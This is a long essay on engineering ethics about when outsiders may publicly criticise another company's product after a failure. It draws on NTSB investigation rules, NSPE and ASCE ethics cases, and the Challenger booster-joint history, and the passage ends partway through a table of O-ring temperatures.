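# When an engineer should publicly criticise another company's product after a safety failure

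## What an outsider knows when a product fails

When a bridge, an aircraft or another engineered product fails, reporters often ask engineers who had nothing to do with it to explain what happened. Suppose a steel footbridge falls onto a road one morning, and that afternoon a reporter calls a structural engineer at an unconnected firm to ask why. The engineer has seen six news photographs and no drawings. Two similar-looking footbridges from the same builder still carry pedestrians over the same road. An official account of the collapse is probably a year or more away.

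The engineer on the telephone is an outsider, an engineer with no role in the product's design, operation or official investigation and no access to its non-public records. This one may have designed footbridges for thirty years and may understand them better than some of the people who will work on the inquiry. But the outsider lacks the design data for this bridge, meaning the calculations, drawings, test results, source code, logs and maintenance records that the maker or operator holds. An official investigation is an inquiry by a public body with legal access to the wreckage and the design data, so a maker's internal review or a newspaper's reconstruction does not qualify.

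### Five kinds of statement

The reporter has asked a single question, but the engineer could answer it with statements that need very different evidence.

| Kind of statement | What the engineer might say | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "In this photograph the cable on the north side hangs loose." | An image or measurement of known origin, time and place |
| General explanation | "In a bridge of this type the cables hold up the deck, and the anchorages hold the cables." | Knowledge of the type, and a check that this bridge belongs to it |
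| Causal hypothesis | "A failed anchorage could have brought the deck down, though nobody has shown that yet." | A mechanism that fits the known facts, and a comparison with rival mechanisms; proof needs the wreckage and design data |
| Hazard warning | "The other two bridges may have the same weakness, and the owner should inspect them now." | Evidence that products still in use share the suspect feature, and that its failure could hurt people |
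| Attribution of fault | "The designer was negligent." | The design data, a record of what named people or firms knew and did, and the standard that competent engineers would have met |

An outsider can easily mistake a causal hypothesis for an observation. Any claim about the sequence of events, such as "the north anchorage failed first", is a causal hypothesis, because a photograph taken after the collapse shows only where things ended up. The cable may have come loose from the anchorage because the deck fell.

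A general explanation can also be taken as a claim about the cause. If a reporter asks why a bridge fell and an engineer explains how anchorages corrode, the reporter will probably write that corrosion is a suspected cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes guidance for company spokespeople. Its *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) allows an operator to describe a vehicle's systems after an accident, but warns that follow-up questions could easily lead the spokesperson to speculate about them. It also allows the operator to give the date of the last major inspection, but not to say that the vehicle had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident. Such a denial is also a causal hypothesis, because ruling out a cause takes as much judgement as identifying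 one.

A hazard warning concerns products other than the one that failed, so its strength does not depend only on how well engineers understand the failure. Suppose one of three footbridges collapses. If a lorry struck it, engineers could know the cause within hours and have little to say about the other two. If the other two have visibly cracked anchorages, a warning about them is sound even while the cause of the collapse is unknown.

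Attributing fault requires a different kind of evidence, because a design can fail without anyone having been careless. Even the NTSB, with all its access, does not assign fault. Under its rules, in Part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

### How an official investigation proceeds

US air accidents are a good example because the NTSB publishes its rules and its timetable. Most of these rules also apply to its highway, rail and pipeline investigations.

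After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all related records until the NTSB takes custody. Until then, people may move wreckage only as needed to free the injured or trapped, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. Afterwards, nobody may access the wreckage or records without authority from the investigator-in-charge, the senior NTSB employee who runs the inquiry. Investigators can enter property, copy records and subpoena evidence, and the NTSB alone decides when and how to test a part. Work at the scene of a major accident typically lasts four to ten days. The agency tries to brief reporters daily for the first few days, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, but its briefers give facts and will not discuss their significance. Recordings of radio traffic between pilots and controllers often appear online within minutes or hours. The NTSB later releases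 a transcript of the cockpit voice recording, but never the audio.

The NTSB admits parties to an investigation at a first meeting on the scene. A party is a company or body that supplies expertise and accepts the investigation's rules on disclosure. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, takes part in every air investigation by right. The NTSB chooses the others from organisations whose staff, activities or products had a part in the accident, usually the airline, the aircraft and engine makers and the unions. Party staff sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, and the guidance attached to that form excludes lawyers and insurers' representatives. It also excludes outside consultants from the working groups except in extremely rare circumstances, so an independent expert can almost never take part.

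This means a manufacturer helps investigate its own product. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency needs this help because it has about 400 people, and that parties such as the manufacturer take no part in the analysis or in writing the report. They check facts and may submit their own proposed findings.

The NTSB publishes a preliminary report about a month after an accident. It gives facts from the scene but no analysis or cause. The agency asks journalists not to use it to speculate about the cause, because the report contains only part of the evidence investigators will gather.

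The next stage is the longest, and the public sees the least of it. Working groups, each under an NTSB chairman, test components, run simulations, read maintenance records and interview witnesses. They may have to return to earlier steps. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the example of an engine analysis that sends investigators back to the manufacturer for more data. Sometimes the agency holds a public hearing with sworn witnesses and releases the groups' factual reports on the first day. Otherwise, it releases them when it opens the public docket, the file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other factual records. This is usually an outsider's first substantial look at anything like design data.

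NTSB staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report, which sets out findings and the probable cause. In a major case, the agency's five board members vote on it. The agency's guidance for spokespeople gives 12 to 18 months from accident to vote for major cases, its general description of the process gives 12 to 24 months, and *Aviation Accident*, its page for families, gives about 18 to 24. A summary of the conclusions appears online shortly after a board meeting, and the full report follows several weeks later. The NTSB can issue safety recommendations, including urgent ones, at any point.

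The Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* reports that even people suing over an accident cannot get access to the wreckage, logs, maintenance records and recorder data until the NTSB has finished, though some information may come out earlier. Fox Rothschild's *No FOIA Disclosure* (2021) reports a federal appeals court ruling that what the parties to an investigation tell the NTSB is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, because the parties act as outside consultants to the agency.

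### Why the parties stay silent

Section 831.13 of the federal rules bars parties to an NTSB investigation from releasing information from it before the NTSB does. A party may share the information internally with staff who need it to address a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge about any resulting safety improvement before making it. The investigator-in-charge must approve any other release of factual information. Under the guidance with the party form, parties also may not give opinions or analysis of the accident to anyone outside the investigation, and the limits on public comment about possible findings last until the board adopts the final report.

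Outside the United States, investigations follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has applied since November 2024. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may send representatives. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, gives the timetable: a preliminary report within 30 days for accidents that draw heightened public attention, a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a public statement on each anniversary. If the lead country publishes neither a final report nor an anniversary statement promptly, another participating country may ask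 it for written consent to release the safety issues, and should release them if it gets no reply within 30 days. When US engineers advise the NTSB in a foreign investigation, section 831.13 still binds them.

One reason for these rules is that incomplete information often leads to wrong assumptions about the probable cause, as the NTSB argued in a 2018 news release reprinted by Torque News. Another is that parties to an investigation have opposed interests and could use what they learn inside it to shift suspicion onto one another. In 2014 the NTSB removed both UPS Airlines and its pilots' union from a crash investigation after they issued opposing statements, according to AIN's *NTSB Reaches Out to Industry on Accident Communications* (2018). A third reason is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if what they disclose is circulated, as an older text of ICAO's Annex 13 warns.

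The NTSB enforces the rule against large companies. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X crashed near Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla became a party to the investigation. According to the NTSB's letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018), its chairman telephoned Musk on 6 April about an earlier release of crash data and explained that breaches typically end party status. Tesla issued another statement on about 10 April. In the letter, the NTSB called this statement incomplete and analytical, and objected that it speculated about the cause. The NTSB revoked Tesla's party status in that investigation but kept working with the company on two others.

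Fortune (2018), however, reported Tesla's claim that it had withdrawn, and that an agreement preventing public release of information "for over a year" was unacceptable. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* reported its argument that silence about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, harmed public safety. The complaint has little force because the rules let a party that needs to alert operators of its product send the investigator-in-charge a draft and ask permission to release it. Tesla had also publicly blamed the driver, which is very different from warning people about a hazard.

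On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9. At a media briefing on 25 June a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information from the investigation and suggested what had caused the accident. Two days later the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party to the investigation but lose access to the information it produced. The NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear at the August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question other participants. It also said it would give details of the releases to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating the company. Boeing said that it deeply regretted the comments and had meant them to make clear its responsibility in the accident, as Swezey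 reported in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*. The NTSB also objected to the executive's analysis of facts that were already public, so the restriction on parties covers commentary as well as non-public information.

These restrictions do not bind an outsider, who has signed no agreement and has no party status to lose. An outsider may analyse the published facts of an accident on the day they appear, which the NTSB punished Boeing for doing. For a year or more, public discussion of the cause is therefore left to engineers who have not seen the design data, because those who know most about the product cannot take part.

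Before answering a reporter, an engineer should check whether their employer or union is a party to the investigation. Party coordinators promise to take all reasonable steps to make their organisation's employees comply with the investigation's rules, so the promise may cover an engineer at the airline or the engine maker who never worked on the aircraft. Other engineers are limited mainly by the clauses on public statements in their codes of ethics and by defamation law.

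## What codes of ethics and ethics boards say about public criticism

An outsider who has signed no agreement with the NTSB may still belong to an engineering society whose code of ethics limits what members can say about other engineers' work. One of the earliest American codes told members to keep technical criticism out of the newspapers. Current codes allow public criticism and rank public safety first, but they also call for a knowledge of the facts that few outsiders have just after a failure.

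### How the rule changed

In March 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE) adopted a code of ethics, reprinted in full in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992). Clause 17 kept technical discussion and criticism out of the public press and reserved them for engineering societies and technical journals. Clause 19 made it unprofessional to give an opinion "without being fully informed as to all the facts", or without knowing why someone wanted it. Clause 7 required an engineer who found a dangerous defect to tell the client or employer, but did not cover an engineer who had neither.

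Under this code, the engineer in the footbridge example could have told the reporter how such bridges work, because clause 16 encouraged engineers to improve public understanding. But the engineer could not have suggested why this one fell. If clause 19 were applied literally to a modern air accident, almost nobody could comment, because only the investigators and the parties come close to knowing all the facts, and the NTSB's rules keep the parties quiet.

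The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a shorter code in September 1914. Hoke (2014), the society's general counsel, reprints its six articles in a centenary column. Article 2 barred members from falsely or maliciously injuring another engineer's reputation, prospects or business. It did not restrict where an engineer could criticise, so it allowed honest and accurate criticism in a newspaper. None of the six articles mentioned the public. Hoke explains that the drafters cared about public welfare but thought it too basic to engineering to need stating.

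A code of the American Association of Engineers, which Luegenbiehl and Davis date to 1924, put public welfare first, but they judge that such early reforms achieved little. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) approved a set of canons in 1946 and replaced them with its own code in 1964, according to NSPE (2026). The canons softened the AIEE's rules. They required an engineer speaking in public to be "informed as to the facts", dropping the word "all", and to use "due restraint" when criticising another engineer's work. The canons still described engineering societies and the engineering press as the proper forum. By 1967 NSPE's new code made the public welfare paramount, and its section on criticism barred only malicious, false or indiscriminate attacks.

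ASCE made the same change in 1976, when its new first canon required engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. Hoke gives several reasons in a 2011 column. The Justice Department was treating the society's ban on price competition as a breach of antitrust law. Scandals had also damaged the profession, including a kickback inquiry over an engineering contract, which led Vice President Spiro Agnew to resign. Two ASCE committees had objected that the code never mentioned the public welfare, which they considered an engineer's main concern.

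Until ASCE's *Code of Ethics* took its present form in October 2020, ASCE had a guideline against maliciously or falsely injuring another engineer's reputation, or "indiscriminately" criticising another's work. Hoke (2023) reports that the drafters of the new code had trouble with this guideline because they wanted to describe good conduct instead of listing prohibitions. They considered keeping it as the code's only negative rule, then settled on section 5h, under which engineers comment on one another "only in a professional manner". Hoke accepts that the new wording is arguably less clear, and suggests using the rest of the code to decide what counts as professional.

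### The clauses in force

NSPE (2021) reprints the current NSPE code, which dates from July 2019. The NSPE clauses below, and two from ASCE's *Code of Ethics*, matter most to an engineer outside the company that made the product. An interested party is someone who stands to gain or lose from a technical statement, such as a competitor, client or investor.

| Clause | What it requires | Effect on an outsider |
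|---|---|---|
| NSPE I.1 | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | Supports a warning about products still in use |
| NSPE I.3 | Issue only objective and truthful public statements | Covers anything said to a reporter |
| NSPE II.3.a | Include all relevant information in professional statements, and date them | The engineer should say what evidence is missing and when the statement was current |
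| NSPE II.3.b | Permits public technical opinions "founded upon knowledge of the facts" and competence in the subject | Often the hardest condition to meet without design data |
| NSPE II.3.c | Before making a statement that an interested party inspired or paid for, name that party and disclose any interest of one's own | An engineer speaking for a competitor of the maker must say so first |
| NSPE III.7 | Do not injure other engineers maliciously or falsely; take evidence of unethical or illegal practice to the proper authority | Directs accusations of misconduct to a regulator or licensing board |
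| ASCE 1c | Express opinions truthfully, and only with adequate knowledge and honest conviction | Close to NSPE II.3.b |
| ASCE 5h | Comment on other engineers and their work only in a professional manner | Can apply to the tone of accurate criticism |

Two other codes put more weight on speaking up. The Association for Computing Machinery's code, revised in 2018, requires computing professionals to report signs of system risks that might cause harm, and says they may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. It also warns that misguided reports can cause harm. In Britain, the joint statement of ethical principles published by the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering says engineers should be truthful in professional statements and respect other people's reputations, but should also challenge statements or policies that cause them professional concern.

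The NSPE clauses conflict when an engineer sees signs of danger but does not have all the facts. Suppose the engineer in the footbridge example has a clear photograph of a cracked anchorage on one of the two bridges still in use. Clause I.1 favours a warning. Clause II.3.b permits one only if the engineer has knowledge of the facts, and the code does not define how much knowledge is enough. A better reading is that the engineer must know the facts on which the particular statement depends, because requiring every fact about the collapse would prevent any outsider from commenting before the official investigation released its evidence. The photograph may then be enough for "the owner should inspect that anchorage", but it does not support "a cracked anchorage brought the first bridge down".

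The ASCE code of ethics ranks engineers' duties, putting protection of the public first and duties to peers last, after duties to clients and employers. An engineer with good evidence of danger therefore need not keep quiet to spare a colleague's feelings. The ranking is less useful to an engineer who is unsure whether the danger exists, because a false warning can also hurt the public. For example, if a false warning leads the owner to close a sound footbridge, people will cross the road on foot.

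The NSPE code also has no clause naming whom an outsider should tell if they think a bridge is dangerous but have no reason to think anyone behaved badly. Clause III.7 requires engineers to report evidence of unethical or illegal practice to the proper authority, and clause II.1.f requires them to report alleged violations of the code. Clause II.1.a specifies whom to notify about a danger to life, but it applies only after someone has overruled the engineer's judgement. NSPE's ethics board has had to settle this question case by case.

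### What the NSPE board decided before 2025

NSPE's president appoints the seven licensed engineers who make up its Board of Ethical Review. Since 1954 the board has published opinions on how the code applies to particular facts, some real and some invented. Each case number begins with a two-digit year. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are included for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, but NSPE (2023), an opinion on voicing environmental concerns in public, still relies on cases from 1963 and 1979.

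In NSPE Case 63-6 (1963), two engineers disagreed at a hearing while a state legislature was considering how to provide water, flood control and electricity. An engineer for the state power commission recommended a series of low dams, an engineer for a private power company recommended one high dam, and each freely criticised the other's analysis. The board found no breach, because equally qualified engineers can honestly disagree about what to conclude from the same facts. It took "due restraint" to mean avoiding personal attacks and offering an alternative conclusion or analysis. It also held that the preference for the engineering press should not stop engineers from advising public bodies.

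Two years later the board extended this to newspapers. In NSPE Case 65-9, a consulting engineer wrote a public letter disputing a highway department's cost estimates for a bypass and proposing a different route, and the local press printed it. The board approved of the letter without deciding whether his route was better. It assumed that he knew the facts because his firm had worked on the connecting highway, and it found the letter temperate and constructive.

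In NSPE Case 79-2, two engineers had designed a higher landfill for a town, and a third engineer, who lived there, publicly argued that it would leak methane into neighbouring property and pollute the groundwater. The board held that all three engineers had acted ethically. The designers sincerely believed their design was safe, and public authorities would settle the question after open debate. The board also allowed engineers to campaign against shoddy consumer products in NSPE Case 67-10, though it noted that they had not targeted any particular company.

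The board did not ask in any of these cases whether the critics had first spoken privately to the engineers they criticised. But all of the cases involved decisions or standards still open to public debate, and none involved a failure for which an investigator held the evidence.

NSPE's Case 84-6, *Participation in Protest Action as Part of a Political Campaign*, concerns an engineer running for the state legislature who joined a workers' picket line after the third death in a year at a factory. In front of television cameras, the engineer held a placard accusing the company of callous disregard for its workers, but had not visited the plant to look into the accident. The board ruled the accusation unethical. It doubted that the statement was objective and truthful, and concluded that the candidate had exploited the deaths for political gain. The board wrote that engineers could hold vigorous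 political views, but that accusing the company of callousness attributed fault, and the engineer had not examined the conditions that might have supported the charge.

Much less investigation was enough in NSPE's *Public Criticism of Bridge Safety*, Case 88-7. A newspaper paid a well-known structural engineer a nominal sum to spend one day looking at a troubled bridge project. Her report described potential problems in very general terms and proposed further tests. The newspaper then ran articles alleging major safety problems, misconduct and incompetence, and she had to tell a state investigation that she had not meant her report to be conclusive.

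The board held that she could ethically do the work but had to require the newspaper to disclose that it had paid her. She also had to take reasonable steps to see that it reported her views accurately and in context. The board repeated that an engineer should give a public opinion only with adequate knowledge and expertise, but it did not object to the one-day visit, perhaps because she claimed no more than her evidence supported. She could tell from a visual inspection that something needed testing, but not that the engineers were incompetent.

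Only one of these rulings, NSPE Case 07-8, concerns the aftermath of a collapse. A bridge had fallen and killed or injured several people. The parties settled, and a court permanently sealed the record before anyone had reported the results of the investigation. Several engineering educators petitioned public officials to reverse the decision, calling it "a brazen violation of engineering ethics and a hindrance to progress in engineering". The board held that the educators had no "duty to protest" under the code but could ethically petition. It found their wording unethical because it considered the sealing a matter of policy, not ethics, and the accusation therefore unsubstantiated and inflammatory.

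The board also decided that the duty to hold public safety paramount did not apply, because the collapse was "far in the past with no direct or current public impact". This is the weakest part of the opinion. The stated facts do not include the date of the collapse, and they do not rule out that other bridges could fail for the same reason. If some could, sealing the record could leave their owners unaware of the danger.

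NSPE's *Registration*, Case 14-12, involved a private warning. A structural engineer visiting another state looked informally at a building renovation and told a colleague in construction about inconsistencies that could make it dangerous. The colleague told the owner, the owner told the designer, and the designer corrected the work. The designer complained to the state licensing board that the visitor had practised there without a licence, and the board fined the visitor. The ethics board held that it was not unethical for the visitor to give an opinion, because the safety issues were potentially serious, but added that he should have told the designer. It also cleared the designer, but it suspected a commercial motive for the complaint and suggested that the complaint should have acknowledged that the advice helped protect the public.

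### Case 25-5: a video about a bridge design

The NSPE board's most detailed opinion on public criticism by an outsider is *Social Media Criticism*, Case 25-5. Engineer T, a professional engineer with a large social media following for engineering content, saw a post in which Firm R celebrated its recently completed bridge design. T had informally reviewed parts of the project at a public meeting held by the firm's client and had come to believe that the design was flawed and unsafe. Without contacting the firm or any authority, T posted a short video that harshly criticised the work and suggested that "any competent engineer" would know better. The video drew hundreds of comments questioning the bridge's safety. The firm learned of it only when a client sent the link.

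Six of the board's seven members held that T could not ethically criticise the firm in public without first raising the concern privately or through professional or regulatory channels.

The majority in Case 25-5 first had to decide whether the code covered Engineer T's video. In NSPE Case 84-1, the president of one engineering society had accused the president of another of acting in bad faith in merger talks. The board wrote then that the code does not cover purely private matters in which a citizen happens to be an engineer, but that it did cover a dispute between leaders of the profession. The majority in 25-5 reasoned that T's following came from engineering content and that the video drew attention to the profession, a firm and a particular project. They added that social media posts spread widely without an editor checking them, so an engineer posting about a project should meet a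 higher standard than the general public.

The majority also called T's "any competent engineer" remark mocking and derisive, and held that it breached the clauses on the dignity of the profession and on respect for others. They did not know whether T was a structural engineer, but wrote that even a qualified bridge engineer could not establish from a public open house that a design was flawed and unsafe. They concluded that T's informal review did not amount to "knowledge of the facts".

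The opinion cites clause III.2.b for this last point, but the words it quotes are in clause II.3.b, which is missing from its list of code references. Clause III.2.b forbids engineers to sign or seal plans that do not meet engineering standards. The error does not affect the reasoning, but anyone who cites the case should correct the number.

The stated facts did not include T's motive. The majority inferred from T's derisive language and failure to contact anyone that T seemed to be seeking personal advantage, or "clout". That inference is weak, because an engineer who fears for the people who will use a bridge can also be rude and not think to call the designer.

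The majority also acknowledged not knowing whether T was right about the bridge. They called truthfulness perhaps the most significant question in the case, but held that T's way of reporting broke the code even if the claims were "true and verifiable". In their view, T should have gone to Firm R first and then, if a detailed review confirmed the concern and the firm was unreceptive, to the professional or regulatory authorities. Under the looser formal conclusion, T was at fault for not first telling the firm "and/or the appropriate regulatory agency", so an engineer who went straight to the agency would apparently comply.

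David J. Kish dissented. He thought the code did not apply because the facts gave no reason to believe that T was speaking as anything other than a member of the public. He also argued that engineers may disagree in public if they are objective and truthful, and that the board's past decisions suggested it would have given T the benefit of the doubt for a letter to a local newspaper or an article in a society magazine. He saw no basis in the code for treating social media differently. He did not defend the video, and suggested that T "reorient their moral compass".

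Kish's first argument is hard to accept. T had attracted an audience by talking about engineering, and the remark about what any competent engineer would know relied on T's standing as an engineer. His comparison with newspapers is much stronger. The board had approved a critical letter in the press in 65-9 and public opposition to a landfill in 79-2, without asking for private contact in either case. In 84-1 it had even excused a magazine article that accused someone of deliberately issuing incorrect minutes, reasoning that the author had probably written it sincerely in the heat of the dispute. A large audience is a good reason to take more care over a claim, but it does not explain why an engineer should have to raise a true and carefully worded claim with the firm first.

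### Whom the rule on private notice protects

The majority could have decided the case on narrower grounds. T had too little evidence to call the design unsafe, and also suggested that its designers were incompetent, which required even more evidence. Either point was enough to fault the video. The majority's broader claim, that even true criticism breaks the code if an engineer makes it through the wrong channels, has little support in the opinion.

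The majority relied on two precedents for prior notice, which means telling the designer, owner or regulator of a concern before making it public. The conclusion of Case 14-12 states, without giving reasons, that the visitor should have told the designer. In Case 11-3, an engineer reported a Canadian firm to a state board for working without a licence. The firm's design met all the engineering requirements, so it endangered nobody. Neither engineer had gone to the public. The majority also attributed the duty of notice to clauses III.1.f and III.7. Clause III.1.f is a general duty to treat people with dignity and respect, which NSPE added in 2019, after both cases. Clause III.7 directs engineers to report evidence of misconduct to the proper authority and does not mention telling the engineer concerned.

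There is still a good argument that the rule protects the public. An engineer can sincerely post a warning that is mistaken, and a rule that excused criticism because it later proved right would reward luck. The firm has the calculations and can often show a critic within a day that an apparent flaw is harmless, or find that it is real and correct it. A regulator, unlike a critic posting a video, can close a bridge. In T's case, the firm had only recently completed the design and nothing in the facts suggests that anyone was yet crossing the bridge, so a few days of private correspondence would probably not have harmed the public.

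However, this argument mostly supports checking the claim first, so it is weaker once the engineer has done so. Suppose T had obtained the calculations from public records, found an error, had another bridge engineer confirm it, and published the result in neutral language while traffic was using the bridge. Under the majority's reasoning, T would still have acted wrongly by not going to the firm first. Drivers would have benefited if T had called the regulator, but not if T had stayed silent while the firm considered its reply. The opinion refers to the dignity of the profession and says that safety concerns need a "thoughtful, formal manner", but it does not weigh the risk to users during a delay. As written, the rule on true criticism mainly protects the firm and the profession. It would also protect the public if it were limited to unverified claims or to cases where delay is harmless.

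Giving private notice first also fits badly after a failure. Firm R did not know that anyone doubted its design, but a builder whose bridge has just collapsed knows something is wrong. If the maker is a party to an NTSB investigation, it cannot release information from the investigation in reply. Private notice is still useful for a hazard in other products, because the owner may not have noticed it. The right order of private and public steps then depends on how urgent the hazard is.

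### Two ASCE disciplinary cases

ASCE can discipline its members, so its cases have consequences for the engineers involved. In a September 2010 column, Hoke describes a professor whom a state auditor-general commissioned to help review how the state transportation department managed its projects. The review took five months and drew on interviews, visits and project documents. One project was a new single-span bridge with an unusual design. The team found little record that the department had reviewed the design, and reported "serious concerns about the adequacy of the bridge design".

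The auditor-general published the report, and news organisations took it to mean that the bridge was unsafe. But the team had not seen the calculations or final drawings and had never contacted the design firm. According to the firm's president, no one on the team had designed a bridge of this type. At a legislative hearing, the professor accepted that the bridge was safe and that some conclusions might have been different if he had spoken to the designers.

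ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct thought the engineer had criticised the design indiscriminately and without thorough knowledge of the facts, which may have violated the code. It closed the case without disciplining him. He had already publicly withdrawn his most damaging statements, press coverage had gone well beyond the study's purpose, and the firm's president wanted no further attention.

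The professor had access to far more records than an outsider usually gets, but they could show only that the department had failed to document a review, not that the bridge was badly designed. A sound design can go through a poor review process. He told the committee that he had only meant to list questions the reviewers should have asked, and had not known that the report would become public. An outsider talking to a reporter could not claim to be unaware that the criticism might be published.

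The other case, which Hoke took from the committee's archives for a 2025 column, ended in a sanction. A city alderman hired two engineers to find ways to open part of a delayed highway sooner, and told the press that their report had found one. The state highway department's chief engineer told a reporter that the two engineers "clearly didn't know what they were talking about" and suggested that they had acted unethically by working outside their field. Both sides complained to ASCE.

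The committee cleared the two engineers, whose report had proposed a faster way to open part of the highway without faulting the work or its schedule. They had relevant experience with soil and paving, marked their assumptions and preliminary data, and invited other experts to comment. The committee found that the chief engineer, a senior official defending a public project, had violated the code. He had attacked the competence of the two less established engineers in the press instead of treating the matter as an honest disagreement. He had allegedly not read their report, and he could not point to passages that supported his claims. ASCE sent him a letter of censure and told him that his prominence made it especially important for him to set an example.

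### Whom the codes bind and what sanctions exist

These codes bind people, not companies. NSPE asks its members to follow its code, and the board noted in Case 67-10 that it could not protect engineers whose employers punished them for speaking out. ASCE's code applies to all ASCE members, whatever their grade or job. An engineer who belongs to neither society has not agreed to either code, but state licensing laws also include ethical rules, in varying detail.

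The NSPE board offers its opinions as guidance, and NSPE has stated that they do not adjudicate actual disputes. The cases show what experienced engineers consider proper, but an engineer does not lose a licence or membership because of an adverse opinion alone.

At ASCE, a member of the conduct committee investigates a complaint, and the full committee votes on whether the accused breached the code. The committee can then recommend a penalty to the society's Executive Committee. ASCE (2008) lists a letter of admonition, suspension, expulsion, and publication of the action in the society's newspaper, with or without the member's name. Such penalties appear uncommon. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote in 1992 that societies generally did not enforce their codes, that an engineer who broke one was unlikely to face even formal censure, and that most engineers had no licence to lose.

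For a licensed engineer, the more serious threat is a complaint to a state licensing board, which can impose legal penalties such as the fine in Case 14-12. Even a complaint that fails can have lasting effects. A fellow engineer challenged the licence of Chuck Marohn, a civil engineer known for criticising his profession's practices. Minnesota's licensing board quickly dismissed the charges, but the complaint would stay on his permanent record, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Are Engineers Allowed to Speak Up for Reforming Their Profession?* (2015).

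## Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger: what an insider's case can teach an outsider

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened, and by his account his employer punished him for it. Engineering-ethics courses still teach his story, but he worked on the part that failed and objected before it failed, so he is an imperfect model for an engineer who wants to criticise another company's product after a failure. That engineer's position is closer to that of a well-known critic who had no role in the launch and later blamed the Thiokol engineers for the accident.

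### How the booster joint worked

Thiokol shipped each booster in four segments, which workers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked and connected at three "field joints". Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, a guide for ethics instructors, describes the design. The rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the rim of the next, and 177 pins held the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each nearly 38 feet around and about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. The primary ring had to hold the gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty on the inside shielded both from the heat.

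When the booster ignited, the pressure inside rose to about 1,004 pounds per square inch and the walls bulged. According to Boisjoly's *Ethical Decisions*, this widened the gap at the seals by 0.042 inches, so the O-rings had to spring back into shape fast enough to keep the gap sealed. Cold rubber is stiffer and recovers more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

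A delay of a fraction of a second mattered because the secondary ring was a reliable backup only at the start of ignition. Thiokol's charts divided the first 0.6 seconds into stages. If the primary ring failed in the first 0.17 seconds, the secondary would probably seal. After 0.33 seconds it probably would not, so a slow primary ring could leave the joint with no seal.

Engineers inspected used boosters for two kinds of damage. "Blow-by" meant that hot gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed. "Erosion" meant that hot gas had eaten away some of the rubber, which could happen even to a ring that had sealed.

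### The memo of July 1985

Boisjoly connected the leaks with cold after a flight on 24 January 1985. The air was 64°F at launch, but the preceding days had been very cold, and Thiokol later calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters and found that gas had passed the primary ring in two joints, blackening the grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, part of a 1987 conference paper that the Online Ethics Center republished, he recalls telling a review board that he blamed the cold. NASA managers made him soften this for more senior boards. The final chart still listed cold as a factor, but called the condition acceptable.

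In March his colleague Arnie Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then drew the plates slightly apart to see how quickly the rubber recovered. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Thiokol's engineering managers thought these results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

In June engineers opened a joint in the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had apparently never sealed, and gas had started to erode the secondary ring. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that if the same thing happened in a field joint, where the backup was less secure, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that failure would mean loss of life, and asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the problem. His manager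 endorsed the memo and stamped it "company private".

The memo, as Boisjoly published it, does not mention temperature. In it, he warned that the joint could fail on any flight, a broader claim than the one he made the following January.

The team held its first official meeting in August. On 19 August Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seals, and NASA decided to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint. Boisjoly kept complaining internally that the team could not get enough staff or even get its purchase orders processed promptly.

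In October he described the joint to about 130 technical experts at a Society of Automotive Engineers conference and asked for ideas, but nobody offered any. By his account, Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, had ordered him not to say how urgent the problem was. The experts were outsiders who might have helped before the accident, but they did not know that lives were at risk.

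### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 18°F overnight and 26°F at launch time. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29°F, depending on the wind. According to Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting*, the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts for an evening call with NASA staff at Marshall and Kennedy. They recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

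The engineers' chart of O-ring temperatures covered two earlier flights and four development motors, which Thiokol had fired on the ground.

| Motor | O-ring temperature | Did hot gas pass the primary ring? |
|---|---|---|
| Four development motors | 47, 48, 51 and 52°F | No |
| Flight of January 1985 | 53°F | Yes, leaving black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees |
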